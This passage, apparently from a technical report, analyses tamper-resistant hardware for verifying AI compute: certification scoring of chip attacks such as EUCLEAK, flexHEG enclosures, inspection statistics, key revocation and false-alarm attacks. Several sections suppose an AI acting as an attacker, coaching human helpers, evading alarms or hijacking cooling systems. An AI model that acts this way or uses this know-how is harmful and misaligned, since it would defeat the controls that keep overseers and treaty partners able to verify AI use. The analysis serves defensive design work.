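| Devices needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Known-key sample | 2 | 2 | None | None |
| **Total** | **15** | **10** | **10** | **9** |

The combined score falls from 25 to 19, which takes the rating down two bands, from Moderate past Enhanced-Basic to Basic. Finding the attack accounts for 5 of the 6 points lost. Repeating it is hardly any easier, because a person still needs the device, the probe and enough skill to use it.

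The exact band depends on judgements that reasonable evaluators could dispute:

| Change in the assumptions | Human team | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25, Moderate | 19, Basic |
| The equipment counts as standard | 21, Enhanced-Basic | 15, no rating |
| The practice card counts as public | 23, Enhanced-Basic | 17, Basic |
| Repeating the attack takes an expert | 27, Moderate | 21, Enhanced-Basic |
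| The AI also needs over a month to find the attack | 25, Moderate | 21, Enhanced-Basic |
| The AI can guide a layman through both phases | 25, Moderate | 15, no rating |
| With the AI, repeating takes less than an hour | 25, Moderate | 16, Basic |

In all of these cases the AI scores between 15 and 21, at least one band below the human team. The most important unknown is how much skill the helper needs. An AI that could coach a layman would lower the score by 4 more points, while a smarter AI would lower it by at most 3, by finding the attack in under an hour. Roche's seven hours of recording suggest that even this is unrealistic.

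An AI has less of an advantage in an attack that depends on better equipment. Under today's rules, Tarnovsky's attack on the older Infineon chip would score about 28 before any points for samples. It would get 15 points for finding the attack (over a month, an expert and a bespoke ion-beam workstation) and 13 for repeating it (under a day, with the same expertise and equipment). The Joint Interpretation Library rates the operator of an advanced ion-beam workstation as an expert even when the attack is simple and well documented. An AI could plan the cuts, but someone would still have to make them. If the AI shortened the search to less than a month, the score would fall by only 2 points, to about 26.

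Keeping a chip's design secret can add up to 9 points to the score for finding an attack. Designers of proof-checking hardware have to weigh those points against the benefit of letting outsiders look for flaws. OpenTitan's design is public, so it gets no points for secrecy. A secret design loses its points if somebody steals the files or, as Roche did, learns what matters by measuring the chip. A specialist-level AI would probably be good at both methods, though published trials have mainly used public designs.

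### Problems with the scale

Adding points works reasonably well if one factor can't easily replace another, but a clever attacker can often use less equipment. On the smartcard scale, the savings Chuang and colleagues made on their set-up for monitoring server memory would reduce the equipment score from 7 to 3.

Evaluators can in principle handle such substitutions by scoring the easier attack separately, since the chip's rating depends on the lowest score of any attack they consider. But which attack scores lowest may depend on the attacker. Suppose a chip has two known attacks. The first scores 31, mostly for work with an ion beam. The second scores 33, including 11 points for expertise (7 for finding it and 4 for repeating it). The chip earns the top rating. If an AI needs only a proficient helper for the second attack, the attack's expertise points fall from 11 to 4 and its total to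 26. The chip no longer resists attackers with high potential, and a designer who rescored only the first attack, because it scored lowest for humans, would miss this.

Rescoring known attacks therefore gives an upper limit on the score of the lowest-scoring attack available to an AI, which might find a new attack that scores lower still. Humans have already found such an attack. Certificates for some chips implied that every known attack scored at least 31, but for 14 years those chips had a flaw that someone could exploit with an attack scoring about 25 on the scoring above. Evaluators have to consider a catalogue of known types of attack, and the rules encourage them to look for others, but they can't score an attack that nobody has thought of. The Joint Interpretation Library already includes attacks that use machine learning to analyse recordings, and these can defeat some protections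 that withstand older methods. An AI might also find a new kind of leak.

The table also has no entry for the number of attackers. Elapsed time means calendar time, so a week's work by one person and a week's work by 10,000 copies of an AI get the same 2 points, although the copies would do about 190 years of work. Evaluators might count the copies as equipment, which includes online services. The rules give hundreds of linked computers as an example of specialised equipment. But EUCLEAK already has 3 points for specialised equipment, and evaluators normally count only the most demanding type, so the copies would probably add nothing to its score.

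Treating a single AI as equipment gives even stranger results. If anyone can use it for less than €10,000, it is standard equipment and again adds nothing. If only one company has it, evaluators could call it bespoke, which would raise the AI's score for EUCLEAK from 19 to 21. Under another rule, an attack with bespoke equipment should normally rate at least Moderate, which would raise the score to 25, the same as the human team's. Adding points for a rare AI makes sense for a bank that wants to know how many criminals could break its cards, because few criminals would have the AI, but it makes no sense when the AI is the attacker, since it doesn't have to obtain its own skills.

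Money can replace several factors at once. The Joint Interpretation Library notes that an attacker may rent an expensive machine along with an operator, and lets evaluators reconsider whether such a machine still counts as bespoke. But the table has no entry for the attacker's budget.

Evaluators need to treat software attacks separately because these may involve far more code than a smartcard contains. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry group that sets standards for secure chips, has a working group on how to rate these attacks. Its aims include examining large amounts of code in limited time and handling flaws that evaluators can't show to be exploitable. AI systems like the one MacDonald and colleagues built now let attackers examine code far more cheaply than when people had to read it all.

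Sharing secrets between devices can lower an attack's score more than using an AI does. If the attack reveals a master key that all the devices share, the rules give no points for repeating it, because the instructions can include the key. EUCLEAK's score above would then fall from 25 to 15 for the human team and from 19 to 10 with the AI. A designer can prevent this by giving every proof checker its own key, so that an attacker has to get hold of each one.

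## When tamper resistance buys enough time

A certification score describes an attacker whom nobody interrupts. People who protect nuclear material plan for interruption, because they expect every wall and vault to give way eventually. In a handbook on securing nuclear sites, the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, treats a barrier as a way of slowing intruders until guards can act. The same rule applies to a sealed chip. A barrier works if

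time the attacker needs > time to detect the attack + time to respond.

Suppose an enclosure takes 72 hours to open, a sensor raises the alarm after 10 minutes, and responders arrive 4 hours after the alarm. They get there 67 hours and 50 minutes before the enclosure would have failed. If a better attacker needs only 3 hours, the responders arrive 1 hour and 10 minutes too late, although they, the device and the alarm haven't changed.

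A late alarm can leave responders as little time as a weak barrier does. If the 72-hour attacker kept the sensor from triggering for the first 70 hours, only 2 hours of work would remain when the alarm went off, and the responders would again be late. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, doesn't count an alarm as detection until an operator has looked at the video and decided whether the threat is real.

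The 72 hours should also be the time a rehearsed attack takes, which may be far shorter than a first attempt. Once Tarnovsky had a method, he needed only six or seven hours per chip. With a prompt alarm, guards four hours away could still have stopped him, but they couldn't have stopped someone using EUCLEAK, which requires only a few minutes of access to the device. An AI could have helpers do all the slow work on practice copies in another country, leaving only the quick part for the guarded site.

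### A device that responds by itself

A tamper-responsive device can erase its keys without waiting for guards. If its sensors detect a drill within 5 milliseconds and erasure takes another 20, the enclosure has to hold for only 25 milliseconds. An attacker will rarely succeed by working faster, and will usually have to avoid the sensors or stop the erasure.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called flexHEG, which uses enclosures of this kind for AI chips. Each enclosure would hold one or more chips and a guarantee processor that checks what they do, much as the one in the DNA synthesiser checks each sequence. Rival states could then verify limits on each other's AI training without seeing each other's models. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the report, and the companion volume by Petrie and Aarne covers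 the engineering.

A thin conductor winds through the walls of the enclosure, and a circuit measures its resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage). A drill that cuts or shifts the conductor changes the reading. Other sensors detect radiation, laser light, voltage glitches, and unusual or rapidly changing temperatures. Petrie and Aarne want many sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable the whole system by disabling one part. They also mention filling the enclosure with radio waves and monitoring the echoes for changes, though the prototype they cite had been tested only against metal probes.

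The walls can also supply a key. No two meshes leave the factory exactly alike, so a chip can measure its own mesh and turn the readings into a secret number. Engineers call this technique a *physically unclonable function*, or PUF. Suppose a mesh has eight sections, and the chip writes 1 for each section with above-average capacitance and 0 for each one below, giving 10110010. If someone drills through the third section and lowers its reading below average, the chip gets 10010010, which decrypts nothing. This works even if the device has no power during the drilling. But a real chip has to tolerate small changes from heat and ageing, and a careful attacker might stay within that tolerance.

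Measuring the mesh this way may take seconds, which is too slow to detect an attack in progress. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the same circuit switches to monitoring the mesh continuously once the chip has derived its key, and deletes the key if anything changes. While the key is in use, it still has to travel along ordinary wires inside the chip, where a fine probe or a laser could read it. Petrie and Aarne propose placing those wires where nobody can reach them without first destroying the mesh.

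Erasing a key doesn't alert anyone to an attack. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that somebody investigate any chip that misses one. An attacker can't prevent an investigation by cutting the cable, because the missing signal is what prompts it. If the chip signs the signal with a key that the tamper response erases, an attacker who has triggered the response can't fake the signal either.

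### Making the chip useless

Erasing keys protects secrets, but an attacker may only want to run the AI chip without its guard. One defence is to encrypt the chip's firmware with the key from the mesh, so an opened chip can't start. Petrie and Aarne doubt this would stop a sophisticated attacker, who would need to get the firmware only once to unlock every chip. A rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

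The alternative is to destroy the chip. Large capacitors could charge during normal operation and discharge into the chip after a break-in. They need only simple extra circuits, so engineers could add them to existing products. A manufacturer could also build thousands or millions of *antifuses* throughout the chip. A high voltage would permanently close these tiny connections and make the chip unusable. This would be more thorough, but the antifuses would have to be part of the original design. A more experimental method covers the chip with nanothermite, a powder that burns intensely after a small electrical pulse.

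All of this needs power, so an attacker could unplug the device, wait for the sensors to shut down, and open it at leisure. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose adding a battery, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the power on even during shipment, as hauliers do for refrigerated goods.

Cooling may be the hardest part of the design. Sealed cryptographic modules and smartcards use little power, but a single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. The enclosure has to let that heat out without letting anything in. Petrie and Aarne consider a very thin sensing layer between the chip and its cooling plate, or a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any line of sight. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

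Sealing a whole rack is easier than sealing each chip, but chips break down. In one 54-day training run on 16,000 chips, Meta recorded 466 interruptions and attributed most of the unexpected ones to hardware. If technicians can open the enclosure to make repairs, anyone who corrupts a technician can get in too. The owner could instead keep the enclosure sealed and include spare chips, but the spares might run out.

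A proof checker alone uses little power and would be much easier to seal, but the wire from the checker to the machine would run outside the seal. An attacker could cut that wire and send the machine their own commands. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor and the AI chip inside the same enclosure, and to route all data and instructions for the chip through the processor. That blocks the bypass but brings back the cooling problem.

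### Progress by December 2026

Petrie and Aarne hoped to see large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. They ranked a tamper-proof module for protecting AI models eighth in importance among their priorities, and they still describe it as something to develop. They estimate that tamper protection able to resist a state is 18 months to four years away, or between early 2028 and mid-2030. They also note that FIPS 140-3, the standard behind today's best sealed modules, was not designed with state attackers in mind.

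For now, AI companies that fear such attackers would have to rely heavily on secure buildings. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks inside a controlled facility, with double-doored entrances that stop one person from following another in. It also requires AI chips that protect a model even under physical attack. At least one company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures to do this. In a recruitment notice, jonathan h says the company's product prevents chip modifications as small as a nanometre, but gives no test results. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of a sealed AI chip this year.

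The best evidence is still Petrie and Aarne's judgement that states can probably open the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. That cost matters a great deal if the attacker needs many devices. If opening each one cost $1 million, opening 10,000 would cost $10 billion, but many criminal groups, let alone states, could afford to open one.

### Why the number of devices matters

Suppose a country has agreed to seal 10,000 AI chips, and inspectors choose 300 at random to examine for signs of tampering. They have a 97 per cent chance of missing any particular chip. If the country has secretly opened 100 chips, or 1 per cent, the chance of missing all of them is about

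0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05,

so the inspectors find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If the country has opened a single chip, they find it 3 per cent of the time.

| Chips opened, out of 10,000 | Chance that inspecting 300 finds at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | About 30 |

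Tamper evidence is useful against an attacker who needs many devices, such as a country secretly training a large AI model, which would need thousands. It is nearly useless when one device is enough, as for a thief copying a valuable AI model from a chip or a terrorist using a DNA synthesiser, because even inspecting every device might reveal the harm only after it was done.

The figures assume that inspectors always recognise an opened chip. If they recognise only half, their chance of catching the country with 100 opened chips falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Petrie and Aarne mention that people could apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think that defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips would be hard to hide. The country could also report the opened chips as lost, so inspectors would have to treat missing chips as suspect and limit how many a country could lose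 before facing consequences.

Inspections also work only if the attacker cares about getting caught. A state that has decided to break an agreement openly can ignore the seals and open everything. At Tarnovsky's practised rate of about six hours a chip, 10,000 chips would take 60,000 hours, which 100 trained people could finish in under four months. An AI could find the method and train the staff, but each chip would still need hours on a bench. Other countries would have those months to react if they noticed at the start and were willing to act.

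If a system is badly designed, an attacker may need to break only one device instead of many. Chuang and colleagues, for example, extracted keys from Intel servers. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, one such key lets even processors from other manufacturers pass as protected Intel machines. A country with that key could run any number of unprotected chips while 10,000 sealed ones passed every inspection.

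*Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026), from Oxford, proposes an approach that relies less on sealed processors. A device on a data centre's network cables would record a fingerprint of everything that goes in or out. The owner would keep the data and could later show inspectors data that matched the fingerprints. Keeping a year's data from 100,000 AI chips would cost at most about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The device uses common parts, so a small demonstration should be fairly easy. The paper identifies physical security and testing by hostile experts as the likely main technical challenges at full scale, because someone could still run a hidden cable around the device.

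### Making use of the delay

If each device has its own keys, a regulator can cancel one device's keys without stopping the rest. Suppose an attacker needs 3 hours to extract a chip's signing key, the alarm goes off after 10 minutes, and the regulator needs another 5 to tell every other machine to reject that key. The other machines will then be rejecting the key more than 2 hours before the attacker has it, even if the nearest guards are 4 hours away and would arrive too late to stop the extraction.

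Revocation works only if the attacker needs the cooperation of other machines. It can stop an attacker from using a stolen key to certify false claims, or cut an opened chip off from an honest cluster. It can't stop a DNA synthesiser that works on its own once someone has removed its guard, unless the synthesiser needs something from outside, such as fresh reagents.

Machines that are offline when the regulator cancels a key may keep accepting it, so permissions should also expire. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence that names a single chip, so that it won't work on another, and carries a higher number than the chip's previous licence, so that it can't be used twice. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens, without which the hardware stops. If a researcher discovers a flaw, the regulator can then halt intact devices before anyone attacks them by withholding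 new permissions. This may take as long as the current permission lasts. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a chip that must install a firmware update every three months, which could leave it running with a known flaw for most of that time.

Using a separate key for each recipient can slow communication, because a chip sending the same data to several others would have to encrypt it once for each. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for connecting AI chips, each chip instead encrypts its data with one key and gives that key to every chip that should receive the data. An attacker who opens one chip therefore gets the keys of all the chips that send to it, and can read their traffic or imitate them. Petrie and Aarne would limit the imitation by having each sender occasionally sign a summary of its messages with a private key that it never shares.

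Requiring several devices to approve an action can also gain time. Suppose two devices at different sites must both agree, and the 3-hour attacker has one team of helpers. The team needs at least 6 hours to open both, so guards who arrive 4 hours after the first alarm can still protect the second device. Two teams working at once need only 3 hours and finish before the guards arrive. An AI can run as many copies of itself as its computers allow, but each extra team requires recruiting more people, who might report it.

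Two identical devices add little protection if they have the same flaw. Petrie and Aarne suggest using guarantee processors from different manufacturers and having them vote, so that an attacker needs a separate method for each design. They also warn that one corrupted processor might be able to sabotage the chip.

### When a whole design fails

If an AI found a flaw in a device's circuitry that no firmware update could fix, every copy of the device would have to be replaced, which can take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building new protection into all the leading AI chips would take one to four years, and that the older chips would remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Tamper resistance would therefore have to hold the AI off for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

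A checker on a plug-in card would be much quicker to replace, because technicians can change the card without replacing the main circuit board. Data centres already use such cards to manage servers. But a card is also easier for an attacker to remove or imitate, and Petrie and Aarne point out that server-management cards don't sit on the main data path. Designers therefore have to choose between hardware that is hard to remove and hardware that is quick to replace. Because the AI may find flaws nobody expected, quick replacement seems worth some loss of strength, as long as spare cards of a different design are ready beforehand. Designing them after the first break would add months or years to the response.

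### When no response can help

Delay helps only if the attack sets off an alarm. A mesh detects drilling, but not a side-channel attack like EUCLEAK or an attack through the device's own commands. A specialist-level AI would probably be good at finding versions of other known attacks that don't set off an alarm.

Some harm is also done before anyone can respond. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, so an attacker can send it around the world in less than a second. A regulator can still revoke the key, but nobody can retrieve it. A copied AI model is worse, because it keeps working whatever happens to the chip it came from. For secrets like these, the device has to act before the attacker reaches them, because guards can do little afterward except arrest someone.

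The responders also have to be stronger than the attacker, a condition Sandia National Laboratories includes in its definition of a response. A perfect alarm doesn't help if the office that receives it can't act on it. Police can enter a company's data centre, but if the owner is a government cheating on a treaty, the police work for the attacker and only other governments can respond. They may take weeks to agree on what the alarm means. If the enclosure holds for only 72 hours, the treaty would need to settle the response in advance. It could, for example, cut off that country's licences automatically.

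### Using the alarm as a weapon

Sensitive sensors cause false alarms. If each of 10,000 sealed chips gives one false alarm every ten years on average, the owner gets 1,000 a year. If every alarm destroys a chip, the owner loses about a tenth of them each year. To lose only one chip in a thousand each year, the owner would need chips that average 1,000 years between false alarms. O'Gara and colleagues expect even rare false alerts to interfere with AI training, because a large cluster contains so many chips.

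An attacker can also set off alarms on purpose, perhaps to hide a real attack. Suppose one team of responders needs 4 hours for each alarm, and the attacker triggers 20 at once. The team finishes with the last device after 80 hours, which is longer than the 72 hours its enclosure can resist attack. Operators who have seen hundreds of false alarms may also take longer to believe a true one.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and the response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them with a remote command. This is sensible, but an AI that had taken over a building's cooling system could still set off the sensors remotely by overheating thousands of chips, because temperature sensors couldn't distinguish this from an attack with a heat gun.

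A graded response would limit the damage from false alarms. A chip could pause and wait for an inspector if it detected unusual heat, erase its keys if the reading from the mesh changed, and destroy itself only if there were clear evidence of a hole. Attackers would then try to keep every disturbance in the mildest category. Designers could counter this by treating several mild disturbances as a serious one, but that would bring back some of the false alarms.

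Governments have a further reason to worry about tamper responses that destroy chips. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in designing or making the hardware might hide a way to sabotage it, set off by a signal or a timer. A country that depended on such chips could lose much of its computing power in the first minutes of a conflict. It might therefore refuse the hardware, or secretly keep a reserve of unsealed chips.

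Some systems, such as power stations, are dangerous to stop. A device protecting one can't erase its keys at the slightest disturbance, as a device protecting a DNA synthesiser can. It would have to keep working through most alarms and rely on guards, who would need to be much less than 4 hours away.
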